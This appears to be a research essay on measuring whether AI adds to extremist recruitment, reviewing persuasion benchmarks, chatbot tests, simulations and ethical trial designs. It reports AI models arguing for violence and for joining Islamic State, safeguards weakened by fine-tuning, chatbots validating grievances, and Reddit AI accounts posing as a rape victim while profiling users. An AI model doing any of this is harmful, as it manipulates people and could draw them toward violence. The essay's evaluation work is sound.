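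An AI recruiter has to find people before it can talk to them privately. A group can run an open model on its own computers, beyond the control of any AI company, but it still needs accounts on the platforms where potential recruits spend their time. A network of fake accounts that writes to 67,000 strangers a week may be easier to notice than a person who writes to ten. Enforcement is far from complete, though. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack, and the shooter opened another. Tech Against Terrorism once found, in 30 days, 10,000 web addresses hosting verified terrorist content. A lot of extremist material therefore gets past the platforms and already competes for sympathizers' attention.

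Distrust may be harder to overcome. In 2018, when a stranger's message was much less likely to come from a machine, four in five of the people ISD contacted never replied. If sympathizers start to assume that strangers who message them are bots or police, they may stop answering human recruiters too, and AI could then reduce the number of people a group recruits online.

A group that wants more than propaganda or money also gains less from reaching someone who lives far from its members. In a review of online radicalization, CREST found that paths into violent extremism most often combine online and offline influences. People on these mixed paths show the greatest engagement and intent, while those on mainly online paths show the least engagement. An AI that writes fluent Finnish could find sympathizers in Finland for a group with no members there, but the group would have nobody nearby to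 meet them.

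## What tests of the model alone can show

A group that wants AI to write to thousands of sympathizers needs a model that will do it. Several research teams have tested models for this without exposing potential recruits to the messages. In a typical test, one model writes the messages, another model or a prepared script plays the other person, and a judge scores the conversation. Researchers can test subjects this way that they could never ethically test on the public, and can cheaply repeat the tests whenever a company releases a new model.

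### Whether a model will try

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE), a test from the research organization FAR.AI. The researchers tell a model to persuade someone of a statement, and a second model plays that person, who starts out disagreeing. A third model judges whether each of the first model's messages is an attempt to change the person's beliefs or intentions, and a fourth identifies refusals. The score doesn't depend on whether the simulated person changes their mind.

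APE has 600 statements, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories. The most extreme category has 100 statements promoting physical violence, mass murder, human trafficking, torture or the sexual abuse of children. Every model argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o also argued for 59 of the 100 extreme ones, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its safeguards against helping someone commit a crime were evidently much stronger than those against persuading someone to commit one.

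In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues published a retest, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The table shows how often models from three companies attempted persuasion in the extreme category.

| Company | 2025 test | February 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 59% | GPT-5.1: near 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near 0% |
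| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 30–35% | Gemini 3 Pro: about 90% or 25%, depending on the setting |

The two figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from settings that control how much reasoning the model does before it answers. It attempted persuasion far more often on the low setting. With a plainer instruction, its attempt rate was 75%. The reasoning setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

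OpenAI's improvement looks larger than it was because the table starts with GPT-4o. Two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, already refused nearly all the extreme topics in 2025. Google's rate rose and fell sharply from one Gemini Pro release to the next, so the February result is a poor guide to later versions.

These percentages don't measure how often a model would recruit for a terrorist group, because none of the five kinds of extreme statement is specifically about joining one. APE does include recruitment, and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining Islamic State when the researchers told it to. But a model might refuse to defend child abuse and still argue for a militant group, or the reverse.

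The scoring is fairly reliable for a yes-or-no question. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages, and the judge model agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time, or 77% for the extreme topics. The sample deliberately included many unusual cases, so agreement on ordinary messages is probably higher. Replacing the judge with four other models changed GPT-4o's rate by only a few points in most cases.

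The judge was much worse at recognizing the strength of an attempt. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade at a particular strength on a 100-point scale, the judge identified the right level about 2% of the time, barely better than guessing. APE therefore counts weak and strong attempts the same. It also normally covers only three exchanges, while recruitment can take weeks. In a ten-turn version, attempts became less common as conversations drifted off the subject or the persuader turned to flattery, so a model that complies at first may not continue to do so.

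GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 48–91% of statements in each extreme subcategory, and on 93–100% after it was fine-tuned to weaken its safeguards. A low score is therefore good evidence about the product ordinary customers use, but weaker evidence about what a determined group could do with an altered model.

### How chatbots respond to a grievance

In APE, the model is told to persuade, but when someone confides in an ordinary chatbot, the risk is usually that it will agree with them too readily.

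The Christchurch Call Foundation designed its Elevate benchmark to test for this. The Foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. In the interview *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), the Foundation's adviser Mackenzie Rice says that earlier safety work on AI and terrorism had concentrated on attack planning, weapons and propaganda. A benchmark that Tech Against Terrorism launched in July 2026 also tests operational help. Rice's team instead wanted to know how chatbots affect someone whose motivation to cause harm is still developing.

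*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* (Windeler and Rice) tests 11 chatbots in conversations with a simulated user. In some scenarios, the user looks for information about extremism, and the chatbot should recognize when to refuse or give only part of an answer. In others, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more ideological. The researchers base the scenarios on published evidence about extremism and have them checked by a panel of experts, including people who work with those leaving violent movements.

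A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. Rice chose this rule because experts disagree about where harm begins, especially when a user may only be venting. As a result, a conversation that two of three judges fail counts the same as one that all three fail. Of the two kinds of failure, adding an ideology to a personal complaint is closer to recruitment, because recruiters do the same thing. Answering a dangerous question too fully may only inform a student who was never going to join anything.

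In the ISD study, Dukić and colleagues tested longer exchanges with ten chatbots and companion apps. They scored about 1,800 responses across three phases, in which the user explores extremist ideas, then holds them, then moves towards action. More than half of the responses from mainstream systems challenged the user or redirected the conversation. Only Claude did this consistently while also recognizing the wider path towards radicalization.

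The chatbots did not become noticeably more careful as the user moved closer to action. They also tended to keep their initial approach, so one that began by going along with the user often continued to do so. Average risk still rose as conversations went on, while APE's persuaders made fewer attempts to persuade over time. These results are compatible, because a model may gradually lose track of an instruction to persuade and may also gradually give way to a user who keeps pressing a grievance. In both cases, a test of only the first reply would miss how the model's behavior changes later in a long conversation.

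The higher-risk responses in the ISD study more often endorsed conspiracy theories than called for violence. Such endorsements could still help a recruiter, because someone who already believes in a plot needs less persuading about who is to blame.

A fair test of uplift would compare the chatbot with whatever the user would otherwise have turned to. A chatbot that agrees with the user one time in 30 and challenges them more than half the time could make recruitment more likely if it replaces a sensible friend, but less likely (negative uplift) if it replaces an extremist forum.

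### Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones

Researchers could estimate the effect of extremist messages without endangering anyone if a model could respond as a real person would. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* describes a simulation of this kind with 3,309 personas, each based on one respondent's answers to a large American survey. The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played both the persona and the agent trying to influence it. Each conversation lasted 30 turns, and the persona filled in a questionnaire every five turns.

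In one condition, the influencer promoted a belief the persona considered unimportant, while in another it reinforced one that mattered to the persona. Reinforcement had larger effects on all six measures, including money pledged and support for violence. None of the several tactics tested, which included flattery and criticism of opponents, worked best on every measure.

The important beliefs include the view that time outdoors improves well-being, and the unimportant ones include a preference for mountains over beaches. Few people would become more willing to go to war over a preference for mountains, however good the argument. The persona's answers may therefore reflect the model matching the tone of an increasingly intense conversation more than anything like human conviction.

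The researchers considered a similar objection, that the personas might be agreeing with everything or drifting towards higher numbers. They found that reinforcing one belief also strengthened a related belief, while answers about an unrelated one stayed fairly stable. This is good evidence against general drift, but it doesn't show that the personas work like people. A language model learns which ideas tend to appear together and could produce the same pattern from those associations.

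APE depends less on realistic simulation because it scores only the persuader. Kowal and colleagues chose this design partly because other researchers dispute whether models can imitate human thinking. The simulated person still has some effect on the score. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o in that role, GPT-4o's refusals as persuader fell from 28% to 19%.

Akbulut and colleagues supplemented their experiments on people with simulated conversations, and the AI used manipulative tactics more often in the simulated ones. They think this was probably because simulated participants interacted differently from real ones. In that case, a test with simulated users would have overstated how often the model manipulates real users. In conversations about extremism, such a test might instead understate it, because a real user could be angrier or more persistent than a model playing one.

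Simulations are still useful for deciding what to test on people. For example, the simulated advantage of reinforcing existing beliefs fits the petition experiments, in which most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. This agreement makes the hypothesis more plausible, but the size of the simulated effect doesn't predict the size of the effect on people.

### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

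If models that used more manipulative tactics also changed more minds, developers could count the tactics and skip the human trials. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They ran three experiments in each country, one each on public policy, investing and health supplements.

About a third of participants, the control group, read a set of cards that argued for one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. For half of this second group, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then rated their beliefs again and decided whether to take small actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Because the control group also received one-sided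 persuasion, the study estimates what an AI conversation adds to a static message.

The researchers used a judge model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, attacks on other groups, and false urgency. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked the AI to be manipulative and 8.8% when they had not. They detected no difference between the two versions of the AI in how many participants strengthened or reversed their opinions or agreed to sign a petition, although they could have missed a small advantage for the more manipulative version. Both versions did better than the cards on these outcomes.

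Results in the other subjects were more mixed. For investing, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing views, but had no detectable advantage in reversing views or getting people to risk their bonus. For health, it reversed more people's views than either the other AI or the cards. The researchers did not count tactics in these two subjects, so we can't tell how closely the differences followed the amount of manipulation.

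In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it attacked other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. No tactic was significantly linked to behaviour. The researchers did not randomly assign individual tactics, so these results don't establish that hostility towards outsiders works or that fear backfires. The AI may have turned to fear and guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

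The study also gives little support for applying results from one setting to another. The AI's advantage over the cards was largest in investing and smallest in health, partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to act in the policy and health experiments even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But those comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read cards, so they may show only that some populations sign and donate more readily.

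Extremist recruitment differs more from each of these settings than the settings differ from one another. King notes that the study did not cover terrorism, which Google tests separately, and that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### From willingness to uplift

Refusals can prevent uplift completely only if every model that is good enough to recruit people refuses reliably. Otherwise a recruiter can use the most capable model that complies. An average refusal rate across companies is therefore less informative than it looks, because nine models that refuse do little to stop a group that has access to another model that complies.

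In the original invented example, a model that gives each person a 1.3% chance of joining adds 110 recruits, and a weaker one that gives a 0.9% chance adds 70. If the better model refuses and the group switches to the weaker one, the refusal prevents only 40 of the 110 added recruits, even though the better model's APE score has fallen to zero. If the weaker model had no effect on anyone, replacing human recruiters with it would leave the group with fewer members, so a sensible group would not use it.

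Refusals therefore matter less if the models that comply are nearly as persuasive as the best ones, and none of these tests measures that gap. It may be small. In the large British study of political persuasion, extra training made a small open model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

Refusals probably matter more when no recruiter is involved. A lonely person with a grievance is unlikely to alter a model or compare ten of them, so what that person hears depends on how a popular chatbot ordinarily behaves. For such people, the ISD and Elevate tests are closer to the real situation than APE, but they still can't show how many would join a group.

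### Company thresholds and European law

Developers treat manipulation partly as a matter of what their models will write. Kowal and colleagues judged that the extreme messages in their 2025 test, APE, clearly broke the published policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A test like this can show such a breach without evidence that the messages would persuade anyone.

Google's exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, as King described it in March 2026, depends on how far someone could use a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour, not on what the model will write. A model that will argue for terrorism could therefore still fall below the threshold if it persuaded nobody. Google uses the DeepMind experiments to help test for this capability.

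Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier versions, but found no evidence that it was more effective. In their retest, Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the experiment had too few participants to confirm a difference. They think Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more effective at manipulation as well as more willing to attempt it. An increase is a reasonable best guess from those figures, but the margins of error are wide enough that there may have been no change.

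According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Counting manipulative tactics can't show that significant harm is likely, because using more tactics did not reliably change more minds. Experiments with people can't show this directly either, because they have to use harmless outcomes as stand-ins for real harm.

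## Which human studies could measure the uplift

No researcher may try to recruit people into a violent group to test how well an AI can do it, because a successful trial would produce real recruits. Researchers therefore have to test AI on something that resembles recruitment, or study recruitment they played no part in.

### What consent protects

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit went wrong even though it had nothing to do with extremism. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers ran AI accounts on the debating forum r/ChangeMyView without telling Reddit, the forum's moderators or the people they were trying to persuade. *META*, the moderators' post about the experiment (CMV Mod Team, 2025), reports that some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers used a second AI model to guess each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics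 from their old posts, so that the first could tailor its arguments.

The researchers replied that people on this forum ask for counter-arguments, that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. But the university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee gave the team nonbinding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The team switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a formal warning. The team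 later decided not to publish.

Ethics committees sometimes let researchers study people without their consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would first check that the risks are no greater than those of daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge is worth the intrusion. She says researchers should also tell people what happened as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the Reddit moderators' permission, because they look after the community. A covert trial of extremist persuasion would fail the first check, since being drawn towards a violent movement is not a risk of daily life for most people.

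Studies with consent also produce better evidence. Volunteers can state their views before a conversation, return months later and receive a correction if the AI misled them. The Zurich team could do little of this with people who didn't know they were in a study. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* adds that the experiment had no controls for bots, trolls or deleted posts, so some of the accounts the AI seemed to persuade may have been bots.

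Asking for consent can put people on guard. In experiments by Orchinik and Rand, a short warning about a chatbot's motives roughly halved its effect. As a reasonable compromise, researchers could ask volunteers to consent to a conversation with a partner who may be a person or an AI and may try to influence them, then explain the details afterwards. Such a trial would probably still understate what a secret AI recruiter could do. The comparison between AI and human persuaders should be less distorted, because both would be talking to equally wary participants.

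### Building a trial

Researchers first have to decide what to persuade people of. Braddock (2020), in *Experimentation & Quasi-Experimentation in Countering Violent Extremism*, describes three ways to study real propaganda without sending anyone to the group behind it. Researchers can remove the group's name, as he did with messages from the white-nationalist National Alliance. They can use a group that no longer exists, such as the Weather Underground, which disbanded in 1977. They can also attribute the propaganda to an invented group, as Braddock did when he credited a story by Hamas to the "Cerbenia Freedom Alliance". He chose that name from ten candidates because test readers disagreed most about where such a group might come from.

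These precautions hide the group but not the ideology, and Braddock concedes that participants could look for another group with similar ideas. That risk seems harder to justify for a long conversation with a persuasive AI than for a single page of text. It would be safer to use a lawful group that asks a lot of its members, such as a conservation group that wants volunteers for one evening a week for three months. Participants could join it, make friends there and drop out. An invented group would carry even less risk, but nobody could attend its meetings, so the trial could only measure what people said they would do.

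Researchers would then randomly assign participants to four arms:

- a chat with an AI about something unrelated
- a persuasive text about the group
- a written conversation with a trained human recruiter
- a written conversation with an AI recruiter

Comparing the AI recruiter with the unrelated chat measures the effect of a conversation that would not otherwise have happened, which the volume effect depends on. Comparing the AI with the human measures the difference in their effects, which the replacement effect depends on. Comparing the AI with the text shows how much of its effect a group could have achieved with a leaflet.

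Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used three of these four arms in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Shortly after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they recruited Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the event. Half talked to an AI that argued against their theory, a quarter read 15 checked facts, and a quarter debated with an AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

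The AI lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second compared with the chat about pets, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list of facts. The list alone therefore lowered belief by only about a point. In the large British study of political persuasion, by contrast, a written message had more than half the effect of a conversation. One likely reason is that the British message argued a case, while the list only supplied information. A trial of recruitment should give the text arm the best available leaflet, or it will overstate the AI's advantage over text.

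The recruiters in the human arm should believe in the group, have time to practise, earn a bonus for success and contact each person as often as the AI does. If the AI pretends to be human, it should write at a human pace. A real group might well have its recruiters send AI-drafted messages, so a fifth arm could test that combination.

To measure what personalization adds, researchers could provide a file about the participant in half of the human recruiters' conversations and half of the AI's. Suppose 3% of people join after talking to a human without the file and 4% after talking to a human with it, while the AI's figures are 4% and 6%. The file adds one percentage point for humans and two for the AI, and only the AI's extra point counts as uplift. Because the estimate of that extra point combines four percentages, each with its own random error, detecting it takes about four times as many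 participants as detecting an equally large overall difference between AI and humans. Researchers could test memory the same way, by letting only some recruiters keep notes between conversations.

To protect participants, a cautious trial would exclude minors, people in a mental health crisis and anyone who already sympathizes with violence. This narrows the result, because these may be the people an extremist recruiter would want. Using a lawful cause partly solves the problem, because researchers can seek out people who already support the cause but have never done anything for it. In the petition experiments, people who already agreed provided most of the extra signatures.

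### Follow-up and correction

Joining takes time, so researchers would need to check after several months who had joined and who was still a member. By then some participants would have dropped out of the study, which can make the AI appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in each arm join, whatever anyone says to them. If 200 of the people who don't want to join find the AI annoying and quit the study, the joining rate in the AI arm becomes 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. If nobody quits the other arm, its rate is 10%, and the AI seems to have increased recruitment.

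This is a realistic worry. In the first experiment by Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 32 people dropped out of the persuasive conversation, while three left the chat about pets and none left the group reading facts. The researchers counted dropouts as people whose beliefs had not changed, and also calculated how far the result could shift if the worst possible mix of people had left. Most of the immediate effects remained. The longer-term results were less certain. A month after the second experiment, belief in other conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower among people who had talked to the persuasive AI. Adjusting for who had come back for the follow-up cut this to 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

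Afterwards, researchers should tell participants what the AI was trying to do and correct anything false. Braddock also recommends warning them that their views may have changed, giving them someone to contact, and perhaps contacting them again later. This debriefing interferes with measuring whether the change in beliefs lasts, but if the cause is harmful, nobody could defend leaving a participant with extremist beliefs for six months to find out. If the cause is harmless and the AI has told no lies, researchers can delay the full explanation until after the follow-up.

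### Talking people out of extremism

Researchers could instead measure how well AI draws sympathizers away from a violent group. The trial could then include people who already sympathize with such a group, and success would leave them better off. Researchers could offer the AI conversation to everyone by using what Braddock calls a switching-replications design, in which half the participants receive it first while the other half serves as the comparison, and then the second half receives it too. After that, no one remains who hasn't had the conversation, so the design can't give a clean estimate of long-term effects.

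The evidence on programmes against radicalization could be much better. *Psychosocial Prevention Programs against Radicalization and Extremism* (Jugl, Lösel and colleagues, 2021) looked through about 14,000 reports and found only nine usable evaluations of face-to-face prevention programmes. The average benefit was half a standard deviation, but only one evaluation assigned people at random. Braddock describes a British review from 2018 in which 31 of 33 deradicalization programmes had no effect or did harm, though many had claimed success rates of 90% or more. He blames a lack of testing.

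Random assignment would sometimes take almost no extra work. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had too few staff to write to everyone it had chosen for its programme of Facebook messages. If it had picked whom to contact at random and tracked the public posts of everyone on its list, the 245 people it never contacted would have been a control group.

The effect of talking people out of extremism may not mirror the effect of talking them into it. People may gain friends when they join a movement and lose them when they leave. An AI arguing against violence has the support of the law and most of society, and often has better facts. People who agree to such a conversation may also be those who already have doubts.

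How well an AI raises a belief can differ a lot from how well it lowers it, even with the same kind of participant and the same topic. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than Gemini 3 Pro did but lowered it less. A trial that tested only arguments against the theories would have ranked these two models in the wrong order as recruiters. The reverse design is therefore better for learning whether sympathizers will talk to an AI, and whether anything it writes affects them, than for estimating its effect on recruitment.

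### Asking about violence

A trial could also ask people directly whether they support political violence, but their answers can overstate that support. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the median published estimate of support for partisan violence was 18.5%, while the median of its own estimates was 2.9%.

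Part of the gap comes from vague questions. People who say "violence" is sometimes justified may be thinking of a shove at a protest or of murder. The rest comes largely from people who aren't paying attention. A common question has five answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers count the top four as support. Someone who answers at random will appear to support violence 80% of the time. In one experiment, 31% of participants couldn't say which state a news story they had just read was about. If that many people answered at random and nobody really supported violence, the survey would still show support of almost 25%.

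In a randomized trial, careless answers would do less damage if they were equally common in every arm, because they would mostly hide a real effect rather than create a false one. But a long conversation with an AI might tire people and make them answer more carelessly. Suppose that true support is 3% in both arms, that 20% of the control group and 25% of the AI group answer carelessly, and that 80% of careless answers count as support. Measured support would be 18.4% in the control group and about 22.3% in the AI group, so the AI would seem to have won over nearly four people in every hundred even though true support was the same in both.

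Careless answers can also mislead researchers about who is at risk. In Westwood and colleagues' data, the gap in support for violence between the least and most aggressive people was 82 percentage points when all respondents were counted and asked the usual question, but 20 points when only attentive respondents were counted and the question was precise. Careless answers could also have inflated the link between aggression and extreme views in some propaganda studies.

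Westwood and colleagues recommend asking about specific acts of varying severity, which reduces measured support to very low levels. Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence* reports that support for partisan murder was around 3% in the weeks before Kirk's assassination and 1% in the weeks after. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA at The Ohio State University, reports that a survey in which an AI asked follow-up questions also found much less support than ordinary polls. But that method would complicate a trial of AI persuasion, because the interview might change the control group's views too. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), from the same institute, reports that explaining their views to an AI interviewer seemed to polarize people slightly.

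In their study of the Kirk assassination, Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked people how much they supported violence to advance a party's goals, violence after losing an election, threats against leaders and frightening someone online. On a scale from 0 to 100, average support across the four questions was 12.1 after the persuasive conversation, 9.9 after the facts and 12.0 after the chat about pets. These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI made people less sure of the conspiracy theory but did not make them less supportive of violence.

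The researchers suggest that support was already too low to fall much further. They may be right, but the study from which they adapted the questions, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues' *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (2022), did lower support by correcting exaggerated ideas of how violent the other side was. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also found that AI conversations made no meaningful difference to support for partisan violence, which was already low. Neither 2026 result is much evidence about recruiters, because a score of 12 leaves plenty of room for support to rise and these AIs weren't trying to raise it.

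### Letting people hide their answers

Some people who support a violent group won't admit it, but a list experiment can estimate how many there are while letting them keep the secret. Researchers give half of the participants a list of, say, four harmless statements and ask only how many apply to them. The other half get the same list plus a statement about supporting the group. If the averages are 1.80 and 1.86, about 6% of people must have counted the extra statement, though nobody can tell which ones.

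This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people per list and a typical standard deviation of one item, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. If the same 2,000 people were asked directly and 3% said yes, the margin would be less than one point. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias these experiments correct is often under 10 points and sometimes negligible. When true support is only a few per cent, a list experiment may add more error than it removes.

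An endorsement experiment is even less direct. Researchers ask people to rate a policy, and tell a random half that a militant group supports it. A higher rating from that half suggests sympathy for the group. *Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments* (Blair, Imai and Lyall, 2014) used both methods in Afghanistan and showed how to combine their results. Both are most useful where an honest answer is dangerous. *Where Terror Lies* (Finkel, McCauley and colleagues, 2021) found that some people in the Sahel understated their support for violent extremism and others overstated it.

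The main concern for a trial is whether the AI changes how honestly people answer. If it convinced a secret sympathizer that extremist views were respectable, he would be more willing to admit to them, and a direct question would wrongly count him as a new supporter. Asking some participants directly and others through a list experiment could reveal this, but only in a very large trial.

Even honest answers would describe support for violence, not participation in it. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, a national survey of Americans, found that most people who endorsed political violence were unwilling to take part themselves. In a trial with a lawful group, researchers would learn more by recording who attends a meeting, who takes on a task and who is still a member three months later.

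### When a stand-in outcome is good enough

A stand-in outcome works if the AI affects recruitment only by changing that outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate condition. Formally, once we know whether someone has signed a petition, or how strongly they agree with a cause, knowing whether they talked to the AI should tell us nothing more about their chance of joining:

P(joins | stand-in, AI) = P(joins | stand-in, no AI)

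It isn't enough for the stand-in to predict joining. Suppose that 2% of the people who sign a group's pledge later join it, compared with 0.1% of those who don't sign. An AI raises signing from 30% to 50%. If the condition holds, the share who join should rise from 0.67% to 1.05%:

0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 0.1% = 0.67%

0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 0.1% = 1.05%

But perhaps the extra signers were just being polite, and their chance of joining is still 0.1%. Recruitment then stays at 0.67%, even though the pledge was a good predictor before the AI was used. A campaign that makes signing easier can weaken the link between signing and commitment.

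The condition can also fail if an AI increases recruitment without changing opinions about violence. For example, it could introduce someone to a member, keep a lonely person company or tell a willing person where to go.

To check the condition for violent groups, researchers would need to know who joins after talking to an AI and who joins without doing so. Even the link between attitudes and violence is hard to test. *MAGA Republicans’ views of American democracy and society* notes that validating its survey measures would require data on violent acts, which "are not available".

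Researchers can use lawful groups to test whether same-day measures are a good substitute for tracking who joins. They could measure opinions, petition signing and small donations on the day of the conversation, then see which of these accounts for the AI's effect on membership six months later. If none does, there would be little reason to trust the same measures for extremism. A measure that does would be the best available substitute, but it could still fail to predict extremist recruitment, because fear of prison and reluctance to hurt people could keep those who were persuaded from joining.

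### How many people a trial needs

Even without the ethical problem, actual recruitment would be very hard to study because it is so rare. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of people each arm needs:

n per arm = 7.84 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)]/(p1 − p0)²

Here p0 is the share who join in the comparison group, and p1 is the share who join after talking to the AI. The 7.84 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

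If one person in 10,000 would join anyway and the AI raises that to two, the calculation is:

7.84 × [0.0001 × 0.9999 + 0.0002 × 0.9998]/0.0001² ≈ 235,000

Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.2 in 10,000 would require about 4.3 million people per arm. The difference is a fifth as large, and the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference, so this alone makes the trial 25 times bigger. The lower total rate reduces this to about 18 times.

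The table adds some easier cases. The second and third rows use the joining rates from the invented example at the beginning, applied to a lawful group.

| What the trial compares | Comparison group | With AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition, against no persuasion | 30% | 50% | about 90 |
| Joining, against no conversation | 0.1% | 1.3% | about 750 |
| Joining, against a human recruiter | 1.1% | 1.3% | about 46,500 |
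| Joining a violent group, rate doubles | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |
| Joining a violent group, rate rises by a fifth | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | about 4.3 million |

The replacement effect is therefore much harder to detect than the effect of an extra conversation. In the third row, human recruiters would have to hold 46,500 conversations. At 14 minutes each, that is nearly 11,000 hours of work, which would cost about £1.5 million at the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers.

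In the fourth row's study, about 24 people in the comparison arm and about 47 in the AI arm would join the violent group. The ethical problem is that the researchers would have caused more than 20 people to join. The formula holds only if the researchers find out about everyone who joins. If they learned of only half, they would need about twice as many participants.

### Staggered releases and safeguard changes

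AI companies often release a model, or change its safeguards, in some places before others. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment, as others did with radio and film. Suppose that reports of extremist recruitment rise from 20 to 26 per million people in countries that get a model early, and from 20 to 24 in countries that get it late. The estimated effect is two per million, because the early countries would probably have seen the same rise of four as the late countries without the model.

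The estimate would cover everything the release changed, including how many people the AI reached and possibly its help with planning or propaganda, so it wouldn't isolate persuasion. It also relies on the two sets of countries otherwise following the same trend. That might not hold, because companies choose where to launch first, a war or an attack can affect some countries more than others, and police may start looking for AI cases once a model is in the news. Users who can't get the new model may switch to a similar one, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

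*Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021) brings together 39 comparisons between experiments and non-experimental studies of the same treatment. It sorts the non-experimental designs partly by whether researchers measured the outcome before the treatment and whether the comparison group was local. A staggered release across countries can provide measurements from before the release, but the comparison group is in another country. A release that reached some regions of one country first would be better because the comparison group would be more local.

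Small numbers are a problem here too. EU countries arrested 486 people suspected of terrorist links in 2025. If a model reached half of the EU a year early and raised arrests there by 20%, we might see 292 arrests in that half and 243 in the other. Chance alone would typically produce a gap about half that size. One large police operation could easily hide the effect or create a similar gap.

In the most convincing study, a company would test a stricter safeguard on randomly chosen user accounts. For a few weeks, those accounts would get a stricter response to extremist grievances while the rest kept the existing one, and then everyone would get whichever worked better. This would be ethical only if nobody knew beforehand which was better and the existing safeguard was already acceptable. The study would show how the stricter safeguard affects real conversations and perhaps whether people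 come back for more. It couldn't show how much AI adds to recruitment overall, because a recruiter can use another company's model or an open one.

Researchers can run smaller field experiments by altering software that volunteers already use. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) altered participants' social media feeds and placed short surveys in them at least a week apart. Some questions were about how likely the other party's voters were to engage in violence, or how far they would justify it. The experiment found no significant effects on these answers, possibly because few people responded. A similar study of chatbots would involve more realistic conversations than a paid survey, but people secretly in touch with extremists would be unlikely to volunteer.

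### Chat logs

A case-control study would compare the chat histories of people who joined extremist groups with those of similar people who didn't. Suppose 40 of 200 recruits had long conversations with a chatbot about their grievances before joining, and 20 of 200 people in the comparison group had such conversations. The odds are 40 to 160 for recruits and 20 to 180 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. Because joining is rare, this would mean people who had such conversations were a little over twice as likely to join.

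The study's main advantage is that it needs far fewer people than a trial of actual recruitment. By the formula above, 196 people in each group are enough to detect a difference between 10% and 20%, compared with hundreds of thousands for a recruitment trial. The study would also include people who had similar conversations and did nothing, who are missing from the published lists of AI-related plots.

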